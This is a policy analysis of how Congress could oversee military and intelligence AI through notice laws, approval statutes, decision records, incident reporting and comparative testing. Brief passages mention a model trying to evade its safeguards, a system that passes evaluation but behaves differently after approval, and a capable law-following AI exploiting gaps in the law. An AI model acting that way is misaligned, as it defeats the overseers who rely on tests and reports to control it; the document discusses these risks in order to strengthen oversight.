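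Policy advice is harder to cover by statute. Most of these bills apply when someone develops a weapon or uses force, so they would not cover an AI-written summary that leaves out an offer to negotiate. Gillibrand's bill comes closest because it would let the defence secretary designate further uses that risk "strategic surprise" or a major mission failure, which might include software that drafts options in a crisis. But it would not bind the White House, the State Department or the Treasury.

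Reserving the final decision for the president would achieve little, because presidents already make it. Congress could instead reserve part of the preparation for people. Many statutes let a president act only after making a formal determination, such as that a foreign threat justifies sanctions. Congress could also require a named official to read the main sources, not only a machine's summary of them, and then certify the facts behind the determination. The president would remain free to choose any policy and take advice from any source. The requirement would slow some decisions by a few hours, but Congress could exempt responses to an attack.

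### Speed and rivals

The main objection to all these rules is that an enemy who does not wait for people to decide will win. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth judged the risk of moving too slowly to be greater than the risk of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. In February, according to Just Security, the Pentagon rejected safeguards that Anthropic wanted in its contract and then labelled the company a supply chain risk. The department maintained that it should be able to use AI it buys for any lawful purpose. That position strengthens the case for a statute, because if suppliers may not set limits beyond the law, the limits in the law are the only ones left.

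The sponsors answer the objection mostly through the provisions they drafted. Kelly exempts supervised interceptors, where seconds matter most. Coons and Reed would allow some unmonitored weapons that proved safer and more reliable than supervised ones. The Senate Armed Services Committee urges the Pentagon in its draft to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, and highlights in its summary that the bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The committee plainly does not regard human responsibility as a reason to buy fewer autonomous weapons.

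Kelly's bill also treats human skill as a military advantage. Because an enemy will try to jam or deceive AI systems, the bill would require operators to prove regularly that they can identify targets and fight without them. A force that has lost those skills could be helpless when its software fails. This is a persuasive argument for training, but it does not address the complaint that approving each attack takes time.

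How much time depends on the task. For planned air strikes, the cost is mainly staff. Fourteen officers working 12 hours each could give ten minutes to every one of the 1,000 targets that American forces reportedly selected on the first day in Iran:

14 officers × 720 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = about 10 minutes per target

A second, independent check would take another 14 officers. The armed forces could find 28 qualified people for a campaign of that size, so speed is a poor reason to skip the review. Speed is a better reason when a missile launcher will drive away within minutes, though commanders can have such targets reviewed first.

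Requiring human approval for each attack is hardest to defend for weapons that lose contact with their operators. If an enemy jams the link, a drone that needs approval cannot attack, and an opponent whose drones don't need it has an advantage. Congress could let an officer authorise the attack before launch, for a limited area, a short period and a specified type of target. The officer would not see the actual target. That is acceptable for warships in open water but not for people in a town. The definition of "materiel target" in Gillibrand's bill would help to draw this line, because it includes military vehicles, vessels and aircraft but never an individual. A vehicle may still have civilians beside it, so the permitted area would matter as much as the type of target.

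The argument from rivalry is weakest for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Neither country can verify the other's promise. But the United States has submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so it gains little by letting a machine launch first. By most accounts, even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was designed to guarantee retaliation if the leadership died, left the final step to officers in a bunker.

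## Notice to Congress and approval by Congress

Congress can require that a person make a decision and still never learn whether officials obeyed. A notice law reduces that risk by making an agency report what it has done or is about to do, but the agency can act even if Congress objects. A stricter approval law forbids an action until Congress passes a statute allowing it. Congress has required notice of secret operations since the 1970s, but it has not yet tried requiring its approval for individual AI systems.

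### How existing notice laws work

Four laws cover operations in which agencies now use AI, though none of them depends on whether AI played a part.

| Operation | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | The president approves it | As soon as possible after approval and before it starts, with exceptions | Intelligence committees, or eight senior members | No spending without a presidential finding; none for late notice |
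| Sensitive military operation | Forces try to kill or capture specific people, act in self-defence or rescue captives | 48 hours afterwards | Armed services and appropriations committees | None stated |
| Sensitive cyber operation | A risky operation against a country or terrorist group outside acknowledged hostilities | 48 hours afterwards | Armed services and appropriations committees | None stated |
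| Sending forces abroad (War Powers Resolution) | Forces enter hostilities, or enter a foreign country equipped for combat | 48 hours afterwards | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Hostilities must end after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress authorises them |

A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must first sign a "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first and write the finding within 48 hours, but a finding cannot authorise something that has already happened. One finding can cover a long campaign. The president must report significant changes in the campaign to Congress, but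 the statute does not specify whether letting software pick the targets would count as a significant change.

The rule on sensitive military operations would cover an air strike on a suspected militant leader, because it applies to lethal operations against specific people. Congress has tightened the rule several times, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The 2013 version required only "prompt" notice, Congress added the 48-hour limit in 2016, and until 2021 the rule did not apply in Afghanistan, Syria or Iraq. Its main clause still does not cover strikes on buildings, even if software proposed many of them. When the military notifies Congress that it killed a man, it does not have to disclose that an algorithm had ranked him first among potential targets.

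The cyber rule has a narrower trigger. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must report an operation if it judges the risk of side effects, detection, retaliation or lost intelligence to be at least medium, or if the actual side effects are that serious. The department makes these estimates itself, so if it underestimates the risk, it may not have to report. Congress has partly closed that gap by requiring separate notice within 48 hours when forces use an approved cyber capability as a weapon, and by requiring quarterly briefings. But autonomous software that can respond to an attack in seconds could start a conflict, and the other side could retaliate, before the first notice was due.

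### Late, narrow and withheld notice

Presidents have taken advantage of vague deadlines. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required them to tell Congress about CIA covert actions in a "timely fashion" without defining the phrase (Congressional Research Service, 2008). In 1980 Congress replaced the amendment with a stronger duty to inform its two intelligence committees in advance, but kept "timely fashion" for operations that a president had not reported beforehand.

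On 17 January 1986, President Reagan signed a secret finding that authorised the transfer of missiles to Iran, and he told the CIA not to inform Congress. Members found out from the press in November. Several months after Reagan signed the finding, the CIA's director, William Casey, reportedly agreed to give the Senate committee advance notice whenever an operation first supplied significant military equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), but he did not mention the missiles. Executive branch lawyers later argued that notice was still "timely" if the president delayed it until disclosure would no longer endanger the operation, which could be after the operation had ended. Congress tightened the rules on findings in 1991 but still allows a president to give notice late if the president explains why.

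Notice can also reach too few people. In extraordinary circumstances, a president may limit notice of a covert action to the party leaders in each chamber and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* examines how this "Gang of Eight" procedure affects oversight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House gave similarly restricted briefings on a warrantless surveillance programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff. A senator who received a restricted briefing on a targeting model would have the same problem.

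Sometimes agencies have given no notice. In 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, cancelled a counterterrorism programme that the agency had kept from Congress for about eight years. Officials defended not telling Congress by pointing out that the programme had never become fully operational. An agency could make the same argument about an AI system it has labelled a pilot or a test.

The War Powers Resolution has a different weakness in the word "hostilities". In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not amount to hostilities after 60 days, partly because American forces faced little danger. The Trump administration reportedly used similar reasoning in November 2025 about its strikes on suspected drug boats. This argument becomes stronger as weapons expose American personnel to less danger, so a campaign by autonomous drones might never start the 60-day clock.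 Congress could prevent that by defining hostilities according to the force used, whether or not any American is at risk.

Presidents have nevertheless filed well over 100 War Powers reports, and a signed finding makes it hard for a president to deny having approved an operation. The failures are concentrated in the cases presidents most wanted to hide, partly because there are no sanctions. In the Iran affair, three officials pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned all three.

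Withholding money is a more practical sanction. In the FY2026 defence act, Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon handed over overdue reports and unedited video of the boat strikes. Congress could similarly cut off money for any AI system whose notice is late.

### What agencies must already report about AI

The existing duties to report on AI deal mainly with autonomous weapons. Congress built them up over three annual defence acts, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain:

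- Since the FY2024 act, the Pentagon has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and give its reasons.
- The FY2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, including those that received a waiver.
- Section 1061 of the FY2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver of the directive. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.

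Under these laws, Congress should learn of a rewritten directive even if the public does not. The waiver notice is also well designed, because it has a clear trigger and an official cannot classify the whole document. But the department has 30 days to send it. In a 40-day campaign, the length attributed to the one in Iran, a notice sent on the last permitted day would arrive when three-quarters of the fighting was over. The law also does not require a new notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring one.

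None of these duties covers decision-support software, which is a bigger gap. Maven could propose a thousand targets a day without triggering any of the duties, because a person formally selects each target.

Another part of the FY2026 act, Section 1533, covers more software, but slowly. It requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and to assess the department's major systems by January 2028. The team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of its main milestones. However, a system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting tool used only by a 20-person cell would not qualify, even if it chose most of the targets in a war. Congress could fix this by adding any system that recommends people or places for attack, regardless of how many people use it.

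The act also created an AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee's report to Congress, due by 31 January 2027, must cover how commanders will keep oversight of their missions and whether people can override AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

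That is the right question for the Pentagon's leaders, but Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only every three months. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on it in March. By the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the department had set it up by the April deadline. Even if the committee started on time, it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. It will exist until the end of 2027, so the defence committees could use hearings in the spring to press for anything the report leaves out.

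Intelligence agencies have lighter duties. The FY2026 act requires each one to track whether its AI systems are effective, safe and lawful, and requires common testing standards (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Congress could order the agencies to send the results of this tracking and testing to the intelligence committees each year.

### Proposals for wider notice

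Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law. The president would have to approve high-risk uses personally, according to Carnegie Mellon University's report on a lecture Deeks gave in March 2026. Deeks chose this approach partly because legislators usually find it easier to agree on procedures than on what to forbid. Signing the approval would make it hard for a president to blame an unknown contractor later. But a president who had to approve dozens of systems would sign whatever staff put forward, so the list of systems needing approval would have to be short.

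If Congress cannot agree on a full framework, Deeks thinks it should at least require reports. In Just Security, Deeks lists several models for these reports, including the cyber notices, the 48-hour and six-month War Powers reports, and annual reports on foreign intelligence surveillance. Deeks's book also proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and a joint committee on AI.

Patel welcomes more reporting but doubts that these models fit. A covert action starts on a particular day, while a battlefield AI system may run continuously and produce thousands of outputs, so Congress would have to choose which ones to hear about. Patel also questions whether members and their staff could evaluate training data or simulations. Both objections are sound, and they suggest that a notice should report a change in how an agency uses AI and include a few test results that a non-specialist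 can understand.

Senator Gillibrand's bill comes close to this. The text published by the U.S. Senate would require the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before first deploying a category of "high-consequence" AI. The notice would describe the mission, tests, safeguards and limits, and identify the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances affecting national security, the secretary could send it up to 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation of the delay. That fixed limit is much better than "timely fashion", but the exception could become routine because the secretary alone decides which circumstances are extraordinary.

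The word "category" is a more serious problem. If target recommendation counts as one category, the secretary might send a single notice and then replace the model, move it to another war and use it to recommend ten times as many targets. Gillibrand's bill handles this better for autonomous weapons that qualify for an exception to its general ban. The secretary would have to certify each system 30 days before fielding it and list any substantial changes since the last certification.

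The bill would also require AI contractors to report stolen models, foreign infiltration or tampering within 72 hours, and newly discovered vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. The secretary would then have seven days to tell Congress. These categories would cover a model that tried to evade its safeguards, but probably not one that was working normally and mistook a school for a barracks, unless the secretary chose to include it. Congress should add any case in which AI contributed to an attack on the wrong person or place.

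An inventory would cover systems that run continuously, because it doesn't depend on an event to trigger reporting. The rescinded 2024 rules required agencies to list their high-impact uses every year but did not require them to publish the lists. Patel proposed that agencies release unclassified summaries, or that Congress require them to review the lists for declassification. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI already publish information about some of their AI systems.

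Congress could require agencies to report their AI systems in two versions, one classified and one public. The classified version would give each system's model, users, error rates and recent changes. The public one might disclose only that an agency uses AI to rank suspected terrorists, that a person reviews every name, and when the agency last tested the software. An enemy would learn little from that, but a person wrongly refused a visa or a flight would at least know that software might have been involved. Public entries could easily become too vague to be useful, so an inspector general should compare them with the classified version.

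### A sample trigger

Congress could combine the best features of these proposals in a clause such as this:

> The head of an agency shall give the agency's congressional oversight committees written notice at least 15 days before the agency first uses an AI system to recommend or select a person, place or object for attack, detention, surveillance or a watch list, or to judge whether an attack on the United States is under way. The agency shall give notice again before it replaces the underlying model, uses the system in a new region or on a new type of target, or reduces human review. In an emergency, it may give notice up to 48 hours afterwards, with reasons. It may not spend money on a use for which notice is overdue.

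The table applies the clause to eight cases.

| Use | Notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maven begins proposing targets in another country | Yes | New region |
| The CIA ranks suspects for drone strikes | Yes | The clause covers every agency |
| A contractor replaces the language model in a targeting platform | Yes | New underlying model |
| A commander halves the team that checks targets | Yes | Less human review |
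| A chatbot summarises reports on a seized ship for the president | No | The summary selects no person or target |
| Accuracy falls because the enemy has changed its camouflage | No | The agency has changed nothing |
| An ally's software picks a target and the ally passes it on | No | The agency did not use the software |
| Software calculates soldiers' pay | No | Low risk |

Congress can safely ignore only the payroll case. Adding all policy advice to the trigger would catch the summary about the ship, but also nearly every document an analyst drafts with AI. Listing the chatbot in an inventory would be more practical. Regular testing should reveal the fall in accuracy, and the clause could require notice whenever error rates rise above a set level. For allied targets, Congress could require American officers to ask whether AI produced the recommendation and to record the answer.

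### O'Keefe's approval plan

Under a notice law, a deployment goes ahead unless Congress manages to stop it. Cullen O'Keefe's 2026 plan reverses this for the uses most open to abuse. As O'Keefe describes it, the plan has six parts:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", in which abuse could threaten the constitutional order and later remedies would come too late. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States.
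2. A statute bans AI from those uses by default. The Posse Comitatus Act works in a similar way, by keeping the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless the law expressly allows it.
3. The statute exempts systems that are unlikely to threaten liberty, possibly including narrow AI built for limited tasks. It also exempts development and testing, which Congress funds generously so that companies will take part despite the risk of rejection.
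4. The president submits a detailed proposal that describes the model, safeguards, test results, authorised users and permitted changes.
5. Congress negotiates over the proposal and votes on an ordinary bill to allow that deployment. It can add conditions, reporting duties and an expiry date. The ban continues to apply to every other system.
6. Officials who wilfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, as do companies that wilfully help them.

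The plan responds to the danger that a few AI systems built to obey could replace many of the soldiers and civil servants presidents depend on. These people have their own values, a duty to obey the law and fewer legal protections than the president, and some of them will refuse an unlawful order or report it. AI systems built to obey would not fear prison or feel guilt.

The more officials an unlawful plan needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or report it. If a plan needs 500 officials and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If AI reduces the number of officials to five, the chance falls to about 5%. Real officials influence one another, so these figures exaggerate the protection that a large staff provides. People have also carried out many unlawful orders, including orders to torture prisoners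 after 2001. But replacing most of the staff would still remove many opportunities for someone to object.

O'Keefe had earlier argued that the government should use "law-following AI", which would refuse to break the law even when an official ordered it to. Such AI would help with plainly illegal orders, but legislators cannot foresee every abuse, and a capable system would be good at finding the gaps in the law.

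O'Keefe's example is a system that combines purchased data, public camera footage, mortgage applications and intelligence to look for crimes. It would probably uncover thousands of real offences. A president could use it to investigate political opponents but not allies. Each search might be lawful, and defendants rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out unfairly. A law-following system might therefore help with every step of a campaign of repression.

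Congress could address this by examining the particular system, much as senators examine a nominee's record and character. It could ask for tests in which officials give the system lawful but abusive instructions, and reject a system that complied too readily. A system that did well in these tests might still behave differently after the vote, as a nominee might. Putting an expiry date on the approval would let Congress examine the system again.

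The plan would need some changes to protect human judgment in war. O'Keefe's suggested list is mostly domestic and does not include choosing targets abroad, though Congress could add that. The exemption for narrow AI also suits a law against repression better than one against mistaken killing, because a program that only recognises tanks will not replace the civil service but can still cause a bomb to hit the wrong place. Such programs should still require notice to Congress, even if they do not need its approval.

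The testing exemption could make the rule ineffective if agencies kept systems in "pilot" use for years, as the CIA's defence of its unreported programme suggests. The definition in Gillibrand's bill would help, because it counts any support for a real military mission as deployment unless it is testing, training or experimentation in a controlled environment. An agency could then test software on old footage under the exemption, but not on people it might soon bomb.

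Enforcement would also depend on the executive. The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and the president could pardon offenders. Companies might be easier to deter, since a later administration could bring charges within the usual five-year time limit for federal crimes.

### Gridlock and frequent updates

If Congress deadlocks, a notice law lets the president go ahead with an AI system, while a default ban keeps the system out of use. This is both the main attraction and the main danger of O'Keefe's plan for a default ban. In July 2026 a motion to open debate on the annual defence bill failed even though more senators voted for it than against, because the Senate usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Under the same rule, 41 senators could block a useful and well-tested system to deny the president a success. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable objection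 but expects automation of the executive to go disastrously without stronger oversight by Congress.

Gillibrand's bill has a faster procedure for autonomous weapons that fall outside its exceptions. The defence secretary would submit a request with a classified annex explaining why a weapon under closer human control could not do the job. Members would have 30 days to introduce a resolution of approval. If a committee did not act within 20 days, the resolution would leave the committee automatically. The Senate could then begin debate by majority vote, limit it to ten hours and hold a final vote. An approval would last three years.

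This prevents a minority of senators from blocking the weapon, but it also lets a president's party approve one without any support from the other party. The draft guarantees a floor vote in the Senate but fails to guarantee one in the House. It also requires the resolution to name the weapon and its mission, but the wording it prescribes identifies only the date of the secretary's request. A better version would guarantee a vote in both chambers and keep the ban in place if either voted no.

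Frequent updates are a problem for any procedure that takes weeks. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year. If Congress approved one exact model, the agency might have to keep using it after a safer one appeared. O'Keefe would let Congress permit some changes in advance, such as security fixes and better interfaces, and forbid others, such as adapting the software to riskier uses.

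Replacing the underlying model falls between those two groups because it may change how the system behaves without changing its stated use. Congress could allow a replacement if the new model passed the same tests as the old one, with no higher error rate in any region or for any type of target. The agency would notify the committees and send them the results. It would need fresh approval only if it added a new use, the model failed a test, or it reduced human review.

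Even notices could overwhelm the committees. If agencies ran 40 systems covered by the sample trigger and replaced each model every three months, Congress would receive 160 notices a year, or about three a week. Agencies should use a standard one-page form that lists changes in error rates and human review first, so committee staff can quickly find the few cases that deserve a hearing.

### Staff, clearances and a technical office

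Secrecy reduces the number of people who could read those notices. Members of Congress may see classified material because of their office, but their aides need security clearances, and the executive controls access to the most secret programmes. Most members would therefore have to rely on a few colleagues and cleared staff when voting on a classified deployment. Congress already votes on intelligence budgets whose details are in a classified annex, but members can compare a budget with last year's, while to judge a targeting model they need someone who can recognise a badly designed test.

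Congress once had an agency for such work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives drawn equally from both parties. The office eventually had about 200 staff and published some 750 reports. In 1988 it published a warning that few executive agencies would have published about a weapon the president favoured. It found a significant probability that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

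A new Republican majority in Congress ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Critics called the office slow and unnecessary, and some conservatives thought it was biased. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so it could reopen the office just by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, has taken over some of the office's work.

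O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO) with a permanent group of experts, staff with security clearances, and secure computers. It would run some tests itself, check tests run by agencies and outside evaluators, and let members try prototypes. Each party would have its own staff, alongside a smaller shared one. This would give both parties a reason to keep the office open, which might protect it from being closed as its predecessor was. But separate staffs could give members two sets of facts. The shared staff should therefore run the tests and produce one set of results, and the party staffs can argue over what to do about them.

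The new office would also have to work much faster than the old one, whose major studies often took more than a year. Congress should be able to afford it. The old office's last full budget was about $22 million, or nearly $50 million at today's prices, which is less than 0.005% of the $1.14 trillion in the Senate committee's defence bill. Hiring would be harder, because AI companies pay far more than Congress does.

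Deeks's joint committee on AI would also have permanent staff, and it could bring together information that now goes to separate defence and intelligence committees. That would help when the CIA supplies a target and the military bombs it. Congress had a similar committee from 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw both nuclear weapons and civilian reactors. The law required the executive to keep it "fully and currently informed". Its members became experts, but they also became such strong supporters of nuclear power that critics stopped regarding them as a check on it. A joint committee on AI would face the same temptation, so the existing committees should continue to receive notices directly.

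## Records, testing and inspection inside the agencies

Notices to Congress describe AI systems in general terms. To reconstruct why forces bombed a particular building, an investigator needs a decision record that includes the data, the model version, its output, and what people did and why. Congress can require agencies to keep such records and test their systems, but it also has to ensure that someone with no stake in the results examines them. Since 2025, the administration has weakened several of the offices that could do so.

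### One strike on paper

The Federal Records Act already requires agencies to document their decisions. But it dates from 1950 and does not mention model versions or confidence scores, so an agency might keep a signed strike order but little information about the software used in the decision. The table shows a fuller record for a hypothetical strike on a building.

| What the agency keeps | Invented entry | Question it answers |
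|---|---|---|
| Input data and its age | Satellite image, 9 days old; database entry on the site, last confirmed 26 months ago | Was the evidence current? |
| Model version and settings | Ranking model 4.2; hides any label scoring below 0.10 | Can an investigator rerun it? |
| Output and confidence | "Vehicle depot", 0.91; 0 to 2 civilian deaths expected | What did the software recommend? |
| Alternatives shown | None ("clinic" scored 0.05) | What else could the officer have considered? |
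| Reviewer and time | Major A, 74 seconds; opened the image but not the database entry | Who checked it, and how? |
| Changes | Strike moved from 14:00 to 06:30 | Did a person alter the plan? |
| Reasons | "Vehicles consistent with military use" | Why did the officer accept the target? |
| Approval | Colonel B, 11 seconds | Who authorised the strike? |

If the building turned out to be a clinic, this record would be damning. It shows that the database entry was more than two years old, that Major A never opened it, and that the software gave the correct label a low score and left it off the screen. The major's written reason adds almost nothing to the software's label. An investigator could also rerun the model with a newer image to see whether it would have changed the result.

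The record would leave other questions open. It would not show why the software labeled the site a "depot" rather than a "clinic". The score of 0.91 means little until testers have checked how often sites with that score really are depots. Major A had the file open for 74 seconds but may have spent that time on the phone, perhaps with a superior who wanted the list finished. The record also omits the sites that the software passed over, so the agency would have to keep separate records of at least a sample of them.

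Rerunning a model can be difficult. Language models give inconsistent answers, so the investigator needs the exact instructions and settings and has to run the model repeatedly. Companies also retire old models, so if a company hosts the software on its own servers, the contract should require it to preserve each version for as long as the agency keeps the records.

Software should log times and clicks automatically, because people in a hurry fill in forms badly. Officers should write their reasons before the strike and add any corrections later as separate entries. Agencies also need records of the targets that officers rejected, or nobody can tell whether they rejected the wrong ones. A copy of all these records should be kept where the unit cannot edit it.

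Storage is a minor obstacle. If each target's record and images took up two gigabytes, the 17,000 targets attributed to the Iran campaign would need 34 terabytes, which would fit on two large hard drives. Raw drone video takes up far more space, so agencies would have to choose which parts to keep.

Policy advice would require different records. In the earlier example of the seized cargo ship, an AI summary of 400 intelligence reports left out an offer to negotiate. The agency would need to keep the reports, the instructions to the software, each draft and the analyst's changes, so that an investigator could find which draft first left out the offer.

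### Record clauses in the 2026 bills

Three of the Senate bills would require records like these. Kelly's and Schiff's both cover "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", in enough detail for a review after an attack. Kelly's requirement applies only as far as practicable, while Schiff's has no such qualification and also covers the responsible commander's actions. Gillibrand's bill would require logging, auditability and record retention before deployment, but only "as appropriate to the application".

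"Decision logic" is the weakest term in these clauses. Engineers can write down the logic of a program that follows fixed rules, but a neural network may have none that a person could read. In that case, the Pentagon could comply by storing billions of numbers, or an explanation the software generated about itself, which may be wrong. Congress would avoid a dispute over what the term means by listing the items in the table instead.

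None of the three clauses expressly covers the age of the data, the alternatives shown or the officer's reasons. Schiff's bill comes closest on data. It would require systems to give operators near-immediate feedback on the quality and sufficiency of their inputs, but it does not clearly require anyone to save that feedback. The clauses also set no retention period. A minimum of ten years would be reasonable, because investigations of air strikes can take years.

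The Senate committee's draft of the FY2027 defence act would also require records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association. Section 1524 of the House committee's draft is looser but broad. It would have the Pentagon update its directive on autonomous weapons to address auditability and traceability, according to Just Security. The updated directive would have to cover AI that only supports or recommends decisions about force, which would bring in software like Maven. It is unclear whether the compromise text of December 2026 keeps either clause.

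### Collecting incidents

One unit may treat an odd recommendation as a fluke when a dozen others have seen the same thing. Kelly's bill, Schiff's bill and the Senate draft would each create a central repository of incidents. Kelly's would include near misses, such as a system selecting a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. It would also have the Pentagon follow the model of aviation safety reporting and brief the defence committees in secret at least twice a year.

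The American aviation reporting system depends on separating reports from punishment. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Kelly's bill would let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal, but it leaves the repository with the defence secretary and does not provide for anonymity or leniency. Schiff's bill would give the repository to the Pentagon's operational test office, which is closer to the NASA arrangement because that office neither commands nor disciplines the operators.

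The House committee's draft has its own reporting programme, open to Pentagon staff and contractors, which the law firm Wiley describes in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. Reportable incidents would include events in which an AI system causes, or could foreseeably cause, unintended harm. This definition covers harm to civilians better than Kelly's does. If software labels a family's house as a depot and a commander then decides to strike it, Kelly's list might not cover the attack, because the software has not obviously malfunctioned and the attack matches the commander's intent.

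Kelly's list includes failures of interaction between people and machines, but only those "affecting command or operator control". That leaves out the officer who trusts a wrong recommendation, because the officer is still in control. Just Security notes that few of the bills specifically require reports of civilian harm or of overreliance on AI, and that none systematically requires assessments of civilian harm specific to AI. The Pentagon's programme for investigating civilian harm still formally exists, but its resources have shrunk drastically since early 2025. A repository can hardly replace its investigators, because people still have to find out who was in a building that was hit.

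### Comparing software with trained people

Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require a comparison with human performance only for a waiver of its ban on autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment. The defence secretary could waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances, after certifying that the weapon's probability of error does not exceed the "documented error rate of trained human operators" doing equivalent work in equivalent conditions. Maven's early software would therefore not have needed to pass this test as long as people selected the targets.

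The Senate committee adopted the ban without the waiver, according to Just Security. That makes the ban stronger, but it apparently removes the comparison as well. The comparison would still be worth requiring for decision-support software, partly because it would force the Pentagon to measure how often its own people are wrong. Testers could run it in four steps:

1. Collect several thousand cases for which they know the truth, such as sites that ground teams later visited or mock targets on a training range.
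2. Give the same cases to trained officers and to the software, with the same information and realistic time limits.
3. Count the military sites that each side missed separately from the civilian sites that each side labelled as military.
4. Report the results, with margins of error, for each region, season and type of target.

The first step is the hardest because militaries seldom learn the truth about places they did not attack, and old files may repeat the mistakes of the analysts who compiled them. Testers know what is actually present on a training range, but it has no real civilians.

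The choice of cases can also reverse the result. Suppose officers miss 16% of military sites and mislabel 3% of civilian ones, while the software's rate for each error is 5%. The table applies those invented rates to two sets of 1,000 sites.

| Test set | Officers' errors | Software's errors | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 military, 900 civilian | 16 missed + 27 mislabelled = 43 | 5 missed + 45 mislabelled = 50 | Officers |
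| 500 military, 500 civilian | 80 missed + 15 mislabelled = 95 | 25 missed + 25 mislabelled = 50 | Software |

An agency that wanted approval for the software could use the second set and report that the software made about half as many errors as the officers. But in both tests the software put more civilian sites at risk than the officers did, which the totals don't show. A statute should therefore set a separate limit for civilian sites and require a test set that resembles the place where forces will use the software. Schiff's bill would help because it requires tests with "realistic civilian presence".

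The definition of an error matters as much. The certification in Slotkin's bill counts only results "inconsistent with commander intent", while the accompanying test results must also count misidentified targets and unintended actions. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a building because an old file lists it as a barracks, but it is now a school. If a missile destroys the school, the narrower definition counts no error, because the commander intended to hit that building. Officials reportedly blamed this kind of mistake for Minab.

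Detecting rare but terrible errors requires large tests. If trained officers mistake a hospital for a military site once in 1,000 cases, testers would need to run the software on about 3,000 hospital cases without a single such mistake to be 95% confident that it does no worse. The number of errors also depends on how many targets forces attack. Software with half the officers' error rate would still produce five times as many errors if it let forces attack ten times as many targets, the increase in pace reported for Maven.

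### Testing people and software together

When an officer reviews each target, the errors that matter are the ones the officer misses. In the first test, the software mislabelled 45 civilian sites. Officers working alone mislabel 3% of civilian sites, so if their mistakes were independent of the software's, they would miss only one or two of the 45. But a school with trucks parked outside can lead both to make the same mistake, and automation bias makes officers more likely to accept the software's label. If they accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels, 30 errors would remain after review, but a test of the software alone would find 45 errors in both cases.

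Schiff's bill makes this part of testing optional. Tests "may include" checks on whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Replacing "may" with "shall" would be one of the easiest improvements Congress could make. Kelly's bill would give the operational test office 18 months to publish standards that include benchmarks for how people and machines perform together. It would also require new tests after any significant software update or change of environment, but only for weapons that can attack without human supervision. Schiff's testing rules would also cover semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon bought them, but most of those weapons would not need the bill's senior-level review.

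Agencies have to start measuring human skill before they adopt AI. The *Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have researchers record how well people perform a task before they use AI, then measure changes during routine work with it. Once a unit has relied on AI for years, nobody can recover that baseline, because longtime members may have lost skills and new recruits may never have learned them.

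The tests should also match the officers' working conditions, including the screen they actually use, the pace of a campaign and some out-of-date files. A test that used only recent images would not show whether officers notice old ones.

### The test office and its budget

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, amid complaints that the armed services tested their own weapons too gently. The Senate confirms the director, who reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. This independence makes the office the natural choice to run the tests, and the Kelly and Schiff bills and the Senate draft would all give it new duties.

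The office has far fewer people to do that work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 staff to 46 and ended the office's contractor support. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported. The compromise defence bill the U.S. House published in December has a section on the office's deputy directors and annual reports, but the office would also need engineers and money for test ranges.

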